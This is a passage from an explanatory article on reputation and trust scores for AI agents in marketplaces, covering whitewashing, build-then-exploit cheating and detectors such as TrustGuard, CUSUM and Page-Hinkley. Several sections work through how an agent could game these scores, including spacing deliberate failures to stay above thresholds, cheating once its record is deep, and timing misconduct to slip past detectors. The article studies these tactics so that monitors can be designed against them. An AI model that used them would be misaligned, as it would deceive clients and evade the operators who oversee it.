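A person might need weeks to build a new record, but a software agent could well do it in a day. In that case, only a stake of more than $44,900, about the value of nine tasks, would make honesty the better choice.

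If every task were worth $50,000 and the profit margin stayed at 10%, the gain and the lost income would both be ten times as large. A new account would still cost $100, and a fixed stake would stay the same. So fixed penalties deter an agent less as its business grows.

A principal who is about to retire has no future income to lose. Someone who has stolen an account risks neither future income nor the stake, because both belong to the account's owner.

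### Why newcomers pay for free identities

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that a community can sustain a lot of cooperation even when anyone can easily take a new name, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from members with established reputations. They also proved that no other equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own actions) can sustain significantly more cooperation.

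The reason is whitewashing. If a community treats known cheats worse than newcomers, the cheats will change their names. The community can then punish them only by treating all newcomers badly, because it can't tell the honest ones from returning cheats.

In the marketplace example, an agent can gain $45,000 by cheating, and an established agent earns $500 a week. Without a stake, newcomers would have to spend about 90 weeks on small jobs before cheating stopped being worthwhile. If the marketplace closed an account after its first failure, the gain would be only $4,500 and nine weeks would be enough. Catching cheats sooner therefore shortens the time honest newcomers must spend on small jobs. But this rule is harsh on established agents, since an honest agent that fails one task in fifty would lose its account after about fifty tasks on average.

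The dues deter cheats only if they cost income. A rule that requires nine successes doesn't reliably impose that loss, because an agent may be able to complete nine trivial tasks very quickly. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) calls it "speed washing" when an agent builds a record in hours from many low-stakes transactions and then exploits it in a single high-value one.

### Score level and record depth

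Both the income an agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal depend on its reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both. It describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1: the level of the score and the depth of the record behind it, with recent activity counting most. If two agents have the same score level, clients give more work to the one with the deeper record.

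In the numerical examples, the business an agent handles in a period is the square root of the product of level and depth, so it is 1 if both are perfect and 0 if either is zero. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee of 6% of this business, or it can take 70% of the business at once, pay a fixed cost, and return under a new identity whose level and depth are both 0.01.

Whether the agent gains more from honest work or from stealing depends on how much it values future income. With a discount factor of 0.90, income one period from now counts for 90% as much as income today, so a steady income that lasts forever is worth ten periods' income. Honest work is then worth ten times 6%, or 60% of the business the agent handles, which is less than the 70% it could steal. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady income is worth twenty periods' income, so honest work is worth 120%, more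 than the agent could steal. Gatta and colleagues suggest setting the factor closer to 1 when clients arrive more often.

The table uses their formula for reputations that change very slowly. It gives the cost of starting again in units of the most business any agent can handle in a period.

| Discount factor | Cost of starting again | Stake, as a share of business | When cheating is the better choice |
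|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | none | Always |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | none | When the agent's business is above 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | none | Never |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 10% | Never |
| 0.95 | 0 | none | When the agent's business is below 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | none | Never |

With a discount factor of 0.90 and a restart cost of 0.05, an agent is honest while its business is small and cheats once its business is large. At a score level of 0.99, it switches at a record depth of about 0.20. In this case, the dangerous agents are those with long, excellent records, which clients trust most. A more patient agent that can restart for free does the opposite, cheating while it has little to lose and becoming honest once its income is worth protecting.

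A higher reputation can strengthen or weaken an agent's reasons to be honest, depending on how much it could steal once compared with the fees it would lose. Gatta and colleagues chose their figures for illustration and haven't tested the model on a real market. In the slow-change case, the reputation of a cheat's new identity also hardly grows, which makes cheating look less attractive than it would where agents can rebuild quickly. In their simulations with faster-changing reputations, the temptation to cheat may rise with reputation in one part of the range and fall in another.

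The model also gives reason to worry about agents that cheat and keep their names. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that must restart from almost nothing with one that continues under its old identity at a lower score. All else being equal, an agent with an established record has at least as much incentive to cheat when it can keep its name as when it must restart, because much of that record survives. In their simulations, forcing a restart generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating was the better choice.

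### What a stake costs honest agents

A stake also costs honest agents money, because they can't use the deposit while it's locked up. For the 10% stake, the table uses an assumed cost of 3% of the deposit per period. That is 0.3% of the agent's business, or one twentieth of the 6% fee it earns. The cost would be lower if the operator paid interest on the deposit.

Gatta and colleagues prove that when agents never cheat, a larger stake never increases the effort they put into quality and can reduce it. Good work brings in more business later, but each unit of that business is worth less if the agent has to lock up money to get it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating.

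The same proof shows that effort tends to fall as an agent's score rises, since an agent near the top has less to gain from raising it further. Effort tends to rise with record depth, because a deep record makes a better score more profitable.

A larger stake can make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business if locking up money costs them more than their discount rate (one minus the discount factor). In the slow-change case, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens above that limit, where very large stakes could encourage the cheating they are meant to prevent.

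### Cheating below the threshold

An agent can sometimes cheat without sacrificing its score. If the marketplace had left the account in the first example open, the agent's score after ten failures would have been exactly 0.90. One successful $5 job would have raised it to 100/111, or 0.901, and the agent would have qualified for $5,000 tasks again.

Under a moving average, an agent can keep cheating at a steady rate for ever. If a share p of all outcomes is good and each new outcome has weight a, the long-run mean score m has to satisfy

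m = (1 − a)m + a·p

and so m = p. The mean score equals the share of good outcomes, whatever the value of a. A threshold of 0.90 therefore tolerates nearly 10% bad outcomes.

An agent that failed at random this often would regularly drop below the threshold, because its score would fluctuate around the mean. An agent that chooses when to fail can avoid this by spacing its failures evenly. With a = 0.02, it can fail every twelfth task indefinitely while its score stays between about 0.907 and 0.926. If eleven tasks are worth $5 each and the twelfth is worth $5,000, the agent delivers $55 worth of work for every $5,055 it collects.

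This agent loses no future income and never has to start again, so almost any gain makes cheating worthwhile. It would forfeit a stake only if someone could show its failures were deliberate, which is hard when honest agents also fail one task in twelve.

With a = 0.1, even a perfect score falls to 0.90 after one failure, so the agent loses access to high-value work each time it cheats. But this may not hurt it much, because if its score was 0.99 before the failure, one successful small job brings the score back to 0.902.

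An operator can't simply remove the tolerance for failures, because honest agents make mistakes too. But a dishonest agent can save its permitted failures for the tasks where they benefit it most. Weighting reports by value wouldn't help if all tasks cost the same and some were easier to fake.

### Deception that nobody records

Some failures never reach the record. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller of refurbished phones. When a phone is faulty, the seller can say so and lose the sale, or claim that the phone is in excellent condition. The score is a moving average that rises when the seller admits a fault, falls when someone detects a lie, and stays the same when a lie goes undetected.

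If the seller lies about a share u of the faulty phones, and each lie has a probability γ of detection, the score settles at

(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

A seller who lies about half of the faulty phones, with a 30% chance of being caught each time, has a score of 0.5/0.65, or 0.769, although the seller's true honesty rate is 0.5. At the same detection rate, a seller can score 0.90 by being honest about only 73% of the faulty phones.

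This gap is zero for a seller who always tells the truth or always lies. With 30% detection, it peaks at 0.29, when the seller lies about 65% of the faulty phones. So a score built from incomplete reports is most inflated for moderately dishonest sellers.

In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's standard example, 30% of the phones are good and buyers take the score at face value. A seller who always tells the truth makes a sale in 30% of periods, and so does one who always lies. A seller who mixes truth and lies to hold the score at 0.769 makes a sale in about 42% of periods. If buyers know the detection rate and correct the score for it, the advantage disappears. This correction is hard in practice because it depends on how many lies go undetected.

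In the model, when the score moves slowly, no cycle of good and bad behaviour earns more in the long run than a steady mixture of honesty and deception. The seller can profit by running down its credibility, but has to give up sales to rebuild it.

Cycles of building and exploiting trust can pay when demand varies. In one simulation, demand rose and fell by 50% over a season of 200 periods. A seller that built up its score before the peak and exploited it during the peak earned 5.4% more than one that kept to a fixed threshold. When the season lasted 1,000 periods, the gain was negligible. Cycles can also pay if each switch between honesty and deception has a fixed cost and the seller can't mix the two at random instead.

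Arcaklioglu and Eksin measure long-run average sales, so their result has little bearing on an agent that cheats once and leaves. In their simulations, a seller who starts with a score of 0.95 gains about seven extra sales while lowering the score to the most profitable level. That gain doesn't affect an average over an endless future, but it could be all that a departing seller wants.

### Reputations that fade and return

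*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) uses game theory to study clients who reason about an agent's motives instead of just reading its score. The agent is long-lived and benefits from seeming committed to good conduct. Clients see only imperfect signs of what it does, but they eventually learn what kind of agent it is, and the false reputation disappears. A pretender profits only by cheating now and then, and each time it leaves a little more evidence.

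This requires the evidence to accumulate, but a forgetting factor gradually discards it. With a factor of 0.95 per task, a failure 45 tasks ago has a tenth of its original weight.

Qingmin Liu's *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011) models clients who have to pay to look into a firm's past, so they look back only so far. A dishonest firm behaves well until its last offence is too old for any client to find. It then exploits the clients who trust it most and starts to rebuild its reputation. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) also found reputation cycles when buyers are fully rational but see only a limited record.

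These cycles arise from how buyers interpret an incomplete history, which the buyers in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model don't do. The model's seller also earns rewards in proportion to its rate of lying and can switch between honesty and deception without penalty, which removes the benefit of cycling. Whether a seller gains from cycling on a real marketplace therefore depends on what buyers can see and how they use it. If a score stops counting old evidence, a dishonest seller can escape its record without changing its name.

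Hu and colleagues note that eBay sellers with strong records can charge higher prices, so real sellers do have something to lose. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) found that eBay sellers' sales grew by about 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. This fits the idea that a seller with a damaged reputation has less reason to protect it, though buyers may also complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint.

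Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some were probably exploiting a reputation they no longer needed. Others may have had a failing business that shipped goods late. The ratings don't show whether sellers decided to leave before or after the bad service, or whether they returned under another name.

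### Can a score restrain an AI agent?

All of these models assume that whoever decides to cheat also bears the loss when the score falls. Hu and colleagues argue that agents built on language models don't fit this assumption. They list eight conditions that reputation needs to work. Among them, the same agent has to persist under the same name, its past conduct has to predict its future conduct, a penalty has to affect how it behaves, and getting a new identity has to take some money or effort.

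A language-model agent includes a model, written instructions, tools and a stored memory. Its operator can replace any of these without changing the name attached to the trust score. New instructions can change how the agent behaves, and its character can drift during an ordinary conversation. A bad review doesn't alter the model, and the operator can delete the agent's memory of it. Running another copy costs little, so an operator can replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds.

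Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents. They compare the problem to the difficulty courts have had assigning responsibility to people with dissociative identity disorder, whose several personality states share one body. They consider AI agents a harder case because they don't have even a body in common.

The obvious reply is that a principal can be held to account. In the exploitation condition, the stolen money, the lost income and the stake usually belong to the principal. A principal who stands to lose $78,000 has a reason to keep the agent honest, whether or not the agent cares about a bad review. Hu and colleagues accept this reply for services with an identifiable operator. They argue similarly that corporate reputation works because shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences.

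They think the reply fails when agents pass work to other agents. The person at the start of a long chain may take the blame for actions they couldn't understand or control. At the extreme, an agent with its own digital wallet could keep running with no principal. Hu and colleagues point to agents on blockchains that already control their own wallets, but don't estimate how much business such agents do.

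For an agent with a known principal, the reply largely answers the objection about punishment, but it doesn't solve the problem of prediction. After the faulty update in the earlier example, the marketplace agent's score would have misled ten clients even if its principal had been honest, easy to find and willing to pay compensation. A company can also replace its staff and keep its name, but it can rarely do so overnight without anyone noticing.

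The reply is much weaker if nobody knows who the principal is. On ERC-8004, a principal can create another blockchain address whenever the old one becomes a liability, so Friedman and Resnick's problem applies to principals as well as agents. Unless the operator holds a stake or can identify the person behind the address, the principal's only loss is having to build a new record.

Prompt injection lets an attacker exploit a trust score that someone else built. The attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Holding the agent's principal responsible gives the principal a reason to secure the agent, but it doesn't deter the attacker, who loses nothing when the score falls.

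An agent without a principal wouldn't need feelings to respond to its score. In Gatta and colleagues' model, it only has to compare the money it can take now with the income it would lose. It is less clear whether language models do this reliably. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models playing a repeated game failed to develop stable strategies from experience, though newer models may do better.

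These arguments support a narrower conclusion than the one Hu and colleagues draw. A score can restrain the principal of an AI agent if the principal has enough to lose, but it predicts the agent's work only while the agent's components stay much the same. Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory resets its reputation. A principal could then no longer earn a score with a good model and keep it after secretly switching to a cheaper one. But every honest upgrade would also put the agent back at a newcomer's disadvantage.

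## Trust velocity and how it is measured

An agent's conduct can change overnight, because its principal decides to cheat or because someone replaces the model behind it. An operator that can't prevent such a change can try to notice it early by watching how fast the agent's score is moving. Trust velocity is the change in a trust score per unit of time or per interaction:

velocity = (score now − score one window ago) / length of the window

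The marketplace agent from the earlier examples went from 0.990 to 0.900 when it failed ten tasks in a row, a velocity of −0.009 per interaction. Over its last fifty tasks, the velocity is only −0.0017 because the other forty were successes. A short window makes a sudden fall easier to see, but it also reacts more to an honest agent's bad luck.

If the agent failed all ten tasks in one day, its velocity is −0.09 per day. If it instead does one task a week, the same failures give −0.009 per week. A daily rate is useful for judging how fast clients are losing money, but it can also change because an agent is idle. Sharif's payment draft penalises idle agents and lifts the penalty when they resume work, so a one-day window would show a sharp fall and later a sharp rise even if the quality of the agent's work stayed the same. Counting interactions instead of days avoids this. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing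 business, does this in a design for scoring AI agents that uses each agent's last 50 actions.

### Velocity in product documentation

"Trust velocity" doesn't seem to have a settled definition in the research literature. Vendors use the idea under several names. Agent Veil Protocol offers "Reputation Velocity", which it describes as a "score change rate" over one, seven and thirty days, with a trend label and an alert flag. Its sample output gives rates of −0.05, −0.12 and +0.08 respectively.

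These must be total changes rather than daily rates, because a score that rose by 0.08 a day for thirty days would gain 2.4 on a scale that appears to end at 1. The agent therefore gained 0.20 over the first 23 days and lost 0.12 in the last week. The sample labels this agent "declining" and sets the alert flag, but a client who looked only at the thirty-day figure would think it was improving.

Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for software that supervises AI agents, describes a similar feature, which reports the change in an agent's score since the last calculation and labels the trend improving, stable or degrading. It does not divide the change by the time elapsed, so the same figure could describe an hour or a month.

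In *How agent reputation actually works*, a post for Agent Veil Protocol, OlegB calls a sharp drop in a trust score "a leading indicator". A drop can come before the score crosses a threshold, but it comes after the change in conduct, because the score can't fall until somebody reports bad work.

### TrustGuard

The research behind the idea is older than these products. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a score to protect peer-to-peer networks against build-then-exploit. They wanted the score to respond to sudden changes, treat a fall differently from a rise, forgive honest mistakes, and reflect long-run conduct. Their formula adds three terms:

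TV = αR + βH + γD

Here TV is the trust score, R is the agent's average rating in the current period, and H is its average over a fixed number of earlier periods. D is the recent change, R − H. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts, and γ is larger when D is negative.

The structure comes from the PID controller, which engineers use to keep a machine at a target. It responds to the present error, the accumulated past error, and the speed at which the error is changing. In the theoretical version of TrustGuard, the third term is the rate of change of R. In the working version, Srivatsa and colleagues compare R with the long-run average instead of the previous period, to make the score more stable.

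One of their simulations used α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, with γ = 0.05 for a rise and 0.2 for a fall. If an agent with a perfect history fails half its tasks in the current period, the first two terms give 0.9 and the third subtracts 0.1, for a score of 0.8. An agent with a history of 0.5 that completes every task in the current period gets 0.6 from the first two terms and only 0.025 from the third.

Since D is just R − H, the formula simplifies to

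TV = (α + γ)R + (β − γ)H

The velocity term therefore only reweights existing information. It shifts weight from the past to the current period, which gets 40% of the total after a fall but 25% after a rise.

Srivatsa and colleagues say they want the γ for falls to be larger than β, but in this simulation it is not. With γ = 1 for falls, history would have had a weight of −0.2, so of two agents with the same poor current period, the one with the better history would get the lower score. This would punish a betrayal more severely, but it would also be hard on a good agent that has one bad period.

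The TrustGuard paper judges its design by the cost to an attacker, defined as the long-run average of the attacker's behaviour minus its score, where behaviour is the share of transactions the attacker carries out honestly. A positive cost means that, on average, the network trusts the attacker less than its conduct deserves. If the score is a moving average, the cost is zero because the mean score equals the share of honest transactions. The paper's simulations also gave a cost close to zero for a system without TrustGuard's protections.

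If the history term H is an ordinary average, TrustGuard's penalty on the attacker comes entirely from the difference between the two values of γ. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the rises above history and the falls below it cancel out, so with a single γ the mean score would equal the mean behaviour. Srivatsa and colleagues also tried a version of H that gives bad periods extra weight. With one past period at 1.0 and another at 0.5, this version gives 0.67, while the ordinary average gives 0.75.

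The simulated network had about 1,024 members. When attackers switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods, their costs were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02 for histories of 5, 10 and 15 periods. The weight was also slightly higher for the longest history (0.9) than for the shortest (0.8), so the longer memory may not explain the whole difference.

An attacker who knows the length of the history can switch at exactly that interval, since the system discards everything older. Srivatsa and colleagues found that this took the least effort of the four patterns they tried. Switching at random times took 2.28 times as much effort, jumping between random levels of honesty 2.08 times, and drifting smoothly up and down 1.36 times. They report only ratios, which rank the attacks but don't show how much an attacker could take.

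A long history takes storage, so they also proposed "fading memories", which keeps recent periods separate and merges older ones into blocks of 2, 4, 8 periods and so on. Eight stored numbers can then cover about 256 periods. With a plain ten-period history, an attacker that misbehaved for 100 periods could recover in ten.

### What a change in score contains

TrustGuard builds recent change into the score. A separate velocity reading leaves the score alone, but what it measures depends on the scoring rule. Under a moving average with weight a, one outcome x (1 for success, 0 for failure) changes the score S by

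a(x − S)

The part in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what happened and what the score predicted. If a = 0.1 and the score is 0.99, a failure lowers it by 0.099 and a success raises it by 0.001.

Anyone who knows *a* and the previous score can calculate the outcome from this change. So velocity can be useful to a client who sees only published scores, but it gives the operator no information beyond what is in the list of outcomes.

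The same is true over a longer window of w interactions. The change in score is then

(1 − (1 − a)^w) × (recent average − old score)

where the recent average gives newer outcomes more weight. For a = 0.1 and a window of ten, the first factor is 0.65. Like D in TrustGuard, this velocity compares recent conduct with what came before.

The alert threshold has to suit the value of a. For example, an operator might set an alert for any score that falls by more than 0.05 within ten interactions. At a = 0.1, every failure by a good agent triggers the alert, so an honest agent that fails one task in fifty triggers it about once every fifty tasks. At a = 0.02, the agent has to fail about three times close together to trigger it.

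In a score based on the last 50 outcomes, each new outcome replaces the oldest one. If an agent succeeds today and the outcome it replaces is a failure, the agent's score rises by 0.02. The score rises because the old failure no longer counts, and the agent's current work may be no better than last week's.

Under EigenTrust, an agent's score can also fall because of what others do, as the honest agent's did when the attacker added fifty fake identities. Agent Veil Protocol bases part of its reputation score on EigenTrust, which it recalculates daily. A fall in that part could mean that an agent's work has got worse or that other agents have changed whom they trust.

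### How a long record hides a change

Under the beta score without forgetting, a failure after n outcomes lowers the score by

S / (n + 3)

This follows from the formula, because the failure adds one to the denominator, n + 2, and nothing to the numerator. The fall is smaller when the record is longer.

| Record before the change | Score | Fall after one failure | Fall after ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
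| None | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 8 successes | 0.900 | 0.082 | 0.450 |
| 98 successes | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 0.090 |
| 998 successes | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0099 |

An alert that requires a fall of 0.05 within ten tasks is least sensitive to failures by the agents with the longest records. A newcomer would trigger it by failing once, and the agent with 98 successes would trigger it at its sixth failure in a row. The agent with 998 successes would never trigger it, even by failing every task from then on. Its score would stay above 0.90 until the 110th failure.

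A recent system for AI agents has the same problem. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a shared memory that several agents can write to, with a trust score to keep out agents that fill it with false information. Each agent starts at 1.0 and loses the right to write or delete if its score falls below 0.3. Every signal about its conduct changes the score by

δ / (1 + 0.01n)

where n is the number of earlier signals and δ is the size of the signal, −0.03 for flagged content. Bhardwaj includes the denominator so that a long history resists rapid change.

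A new agent's first piece of flagged content lowers its score by 0.03. After 26 such pieces its score is 0.304, and the 27th takes it below the limit. For an agent with 1,000 earlier signals, the first piece lowers the score by 0.0027. If its score was still 1.0 before that piece, the 289th gets it blocked. The number of pieces needed for a block grows almost in proportion to the number of earlier signals, so an agent with 10,000 earlier signals would need about 2,650. Bhardwaj tested a different rule, based on the beta distribution, and doesn't report how many false entries got through before a block.

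Some rules avoid the problem because they don't depend on the length of the record. In *IPEK* (2026), a trust system for vehicles that warn each other about road events, each false report removes a fixed share of a vehicle's trust. If the share were 10%, seven false reports would remove more than half of the vehicle's trust, whether it had previously sent ten honest reports or ten thousand. A forgetting factor has a similar effect on the beta score.

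### Normalising velocity

An operator can also correct the velocity itself by multiplying a one-step change in the beta score by n + 3. The result is x − S, the same surprise that a moving average multiplies by its scale factor. A failure then counts as −0.99 for the agent with 98 successes and −0.999 for the one with 998.

The operator still has to decide how much surprise is too much, which depends on how often an honest agent would fail by chance. Suppose an agent that normally succeeds at 98% of its tasks has failed three of the last twenty. The expected number of failures is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.63, so three failures is more than four standard deviations above the expected number. The exact chance of three or more failures is about 1 in 140. A bell curve would put it at about 1 in 60,000, because it is a poor approximation for counts this small. An operator that checked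 every block of twenty tasks and raised an alarm at three failures would get a false alarm about once every 2,800 tasks for each honest agent.

Another way to normalise is to compare an agent with its own recent past. *KYA* (2026), a trust layer for autonomous systems, raises an alert when an agent's signals per minute exceed its average over the past hour by a factor the operator chooses. An agent that averages two signals a minute and suddenly produces ten is at five times its baseline. This measures the rate of events instead of the rate of change in the score, so a long record doesn't dilute it.

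Microsoft's software also counts raw events. It quarantines an agent for 15 minutes by default after more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row, or 10 attempts to use a capability it isn't allowed to use. The failure counter would catch an agent that stopped working altogether, but one success resets it to zero. It would almost never catch an agent whose success rate had fallen from 98% to 80%, because 20 failures in a row would still be extremely rare. Detecting such a decline requires adding up evidence from both successes and failures.

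### CUSUM

A change detector is a statistical rule that raises an alarm when a stream of outcomes no longer fits its earlier pattern. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. Hospitals have used a version of it to check whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients has risen. In *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, Butt (2026) applies CUSUM to yes-or-no trust ratings and credits Liu and Sun with first using it on peer-to-peer trust in 2010.

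The operator first chooses two success rates: p₀ for normal conduct and p₁ for conduct bad enough to need attention. After each task, the detector adds the logarithm of how much better p₁ explains the outcome than p₀ does:

- after a success, ln(p₁ / p₀), which is negative
- after a failure, ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)), which is positive

If the total falls below zero, the detector resets it to zero. When the total reaches a threshold h, it raises an alarm.

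With p₀ = 0.98 and p₁ = 0.80, a success subtracts 0.20 and a failure adds 2.30. The table follows one agent with a threshold of 9.21.

| Task | Outcome | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0 |
| 2 | Failure | 2.30 |
| 3 | Success | 2.10 |
| 4 | Success | 1.90 |
| 5 | Failure | 4.20 |
| 6 | Failure | 6.50 |
| 7 | Success | 6.30 |
| 8 | Failure | 8.60 |
| 9 | Failure | 10.90 (alarm) |

The reset at zero prevents an agent from building up credit. After a thousand successes the total is still zero, and if the agent then fails every task, the alarm comes at the fourth failure. Under the beta score, the agent with 998 successes would need 110 failures to fall to 0.90. Twelve successes in a row are enough to cancel one failure, so isolated mistakes do not add up to an alarm.

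Butt cites George Moustakides's 1986 proof that CUSUM minimizes the worst-case detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof applies only if the operator knows the success rates before and after the change, but on a real marketplace the operator usually has to guess the rate after the change.

The detector's performance also depends on what it counts. On Bitcoin-OTC, a site where traders rated each other from −10 to +10, 56% of the 35,592 ratings were +1. A version of CUSUM designed for bell-shaped data did badly on them. Butt therefore treats every positive rating as a success and everything else as a failure. For one simulated attack, this discards 14% of the information in the ratings, but the detector can use the rest much more effectively.

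After an alarm, Butt's system still uses a moving average, but it changes the weights to 0.30 for bad ratings and 0.05 for good ones and caps the published score at 0.30. TrustGuard treats falls and rises differently for every agent, whereas Butt's system does so only for agents that have triggered the alarm.

### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold catches a dishonest agent sooner but accuses more honest ones. For CUSUM, a simple approximation describes the trade-off:

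delay ≈ ln(mean interactions between false alarms) / information per outcome

The information per outcome is the average amount that each task adds to the running total after the change:

p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

After an agent's success rate falls from 98% to 80%, the running total of its log-likelihood ratios rises by an average of 0.298 per task. Setting the alarm threshold to ln(10,000), or 9.21, ensures that an honest agent goes at least 10,000 tasks between false alarms on average. The total reaches that threshold about 31 tasks after the fall.

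| Success rate falls from 98% to | Information per outcome | Delay with 1,000 tasks between false alarms | Delay with 10,000 | Extra failures before the alarm, with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.273 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 0.298 | 23 | 31 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 0.084 | 82 | 109 | 8.7 |
| 95% | 0.016 | 424 | 566 | 17 |

At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, a marketplace with 1,000 honest agents that each do ten tasks a day would get about one false alarm a day. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 8 tasks to the delay in detecting a fall to 80% and about 140 tasks for a fall to 95%.

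Small changes take much longer to detect because they are easy to mistake for an honest agent's bad luck. They can also do more damage in total. An agent that falls to 95% causes about 17 more failures than usual before the alarm, three times as many as one that falls to 80%. At $5,000 a task, that is $85,000 of extra failed work, compared with about $28,000 for the larger drop.

Each row assumes a detector designed for that fall. The detector in the worked example, designed for a fall to 80%, takes much longer to detect a smaller one. If the success rate falls only to 95%, successes subtract more from the total than failures add, so the total keeps returning to zero. By a rough calculation, the alarm would take well over 1,000 tasks on average. An operator can run several detectors with different values of p₁, but each one adds false alarms.

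The formula also counts only tasks with known outcomes. If one client in five reports, collecting the 31 reports needed to detect a fall to 80% would take about 155 tasks, even if unhappy clients were as likely to report as happy ones.

### The Page-Hinkley test

The Page-Hinkley test estimates an agent's normal success rate from the agent's record, whereas CUSUM needs the operator to supply that rate. *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) adds the Page-Hinkley test to the beta score to detect agents whose conduct suddenly gets worse.

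The test keeps a running total d. After each outcome x, it adds

x − m + δ

where m is the agent's average outcome so far and δ is a small allowance, 0.05 in their experiments. It also remembers the highest value that d has reached. If d falls more than a set distance below that peak, the test raises an alarm.

For an agent with a long record and a 98% success rate, a success adds 0.07 to d and a failure subtracts 0.93. While that rate holds, d rises by an average of 0.05 per task, so it's usually close to its peak. If the rate drops to 80%, d falls by an average of 0.13 per task, and with the threshold of 12 that Parhizkar and colleagues chose, the alarm comes after about 92 tasks. If the rate drops by less than the allowance of 0.05, for example to 95%, d continues to rise on average and the test ignores the change.

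The 92-task delay isn't fairly comparable with CUSUM's 31 because Parhizkar and colleagues tuned the threshold on simulated agents that failed far more often and so had many more runs of bad luck. For an agent that succeeds 98% of the time, a threshold of 12 would almost never cause a false alarm. Lowering it to about 4 would bring the false alarm rate close to that of the CUSUM example and shorten the delay to about 31 tasks. With yes-or-no outcomes, the two methods do nearly the same arithmetic. One failure outweighs about eleven successes in the CUSUM example and about thirteen here.

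The larger difference is that CUSUM compares an agent with a set normal rate, while the Page-Hinkley test compares it with its own past behavior. If an agent has failed half its tasks from the beginning, a CUSUM detector with a normal rate of 98% soon raises an alarm. The Page-Hinkley test probably won't, because the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Parhizkar and colleagues therefore keep the beta score for choosing between agents and use the test to exclude any agent whose conduct has sharply declined.

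## What trust velocity detects and what it misses

An operator watching how fast a trust score moves can look for three patterns: a sudden fall, an unusually fast rise, and repeated swings. Each can be a sign of dishonesty, but each also has innocent causes that may produce the same numbers.

| Pattern | Causes for concern | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | An attacker has taken over the agent, or its principal has switched to a cheaper model or started cheating | Harder tasks, a faulty update, a broken tool, a few unusually strict clients |
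| Fast rise | The principal is buying ratings or collecting them on trivial tasks | A burst of real customers, a better model, a new agent whose first few reports all count heavily |
| Oscillation | The agent alternates between honest work and cheating | Seasonal work, a mix of easy and hard jobs, several people or models sharing one account |

*A Trust Management Scheme for IoT-Enabled Environmental Health/Accessibility Monitoring Services* (Shayesteh, Hakami and Akbari, 2018) describes a trust score for people who report on things like air quality in their city. The model groups users who lie on purpose with users whose sensors are faulty, because the data are wrong either way. But the cause of the bad data matters when an operator considers a penalty, since a user can replace a faulty sensor.

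### Sudden falls

Parhizkar and colleagues tested their combination of the beta score and the Page-Hinkley detector in a simulation with one client and ten agents. Some agents had a fixed success rate, while others switched between a good rate (70% to 90%) and a bad one (10% to 30%). The client kept hiring the agent with the best score until 500 tasks had succeeded, and the researchers measured what share of all tasks failed.

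One of the rival methods was a hidden Markov model, which treats an agent as always being in one of several states hidden from the client, such as honest or dishonest, each with its own success rate. The model uses task outcomes to estimate which state the agent is in and how likely the agent is to switch. The table shows the share of failed tasks when two of the ten agents changed their behaviour, averaged over 100 runs.

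| Behaviour of the changing agents | Beta score | Beta score with forgetting | Hidden Markov model | Beta score with Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 17.8% | 17.1% | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| The two best agents turn bad | 31.5% | 30.0% | 31.0% | 28.6% |
| Good, bad, then good again | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Regular alternation | 16.7% | 18.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% |
| Random switching | 16.7% | 18.4% | 17.9% | 16.7% |

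The researchers repeated each test with four, six and eight changing agents, which gave 20 cases. The Page-Hinkley version did significantly better than the hidden Markov model in ten cases and tied in the other ten. It beat the beta score with forgetting in 13 cases, tied in six and lost in one. It lost when eight agents turned bad and later recovered, because the client never went back to an agent after an alarm unless it had excluded all ten agents.

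Most of the gains are only a percentage point or two, and the competing methods had some disadvantages. Parhizkar and colleagues tuned the alarm threshold on one of the five behaviours but tried only one forgetting factor, 0.8, which gives the last five tasks about two thirds of the weight. A factor closer to 1 might have worked better. The hidden Markov model started with only about ten past tasks per agent, which isn't much training data. The falls were also very large, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would pick up a smaller one, such as from 98% to 90%.

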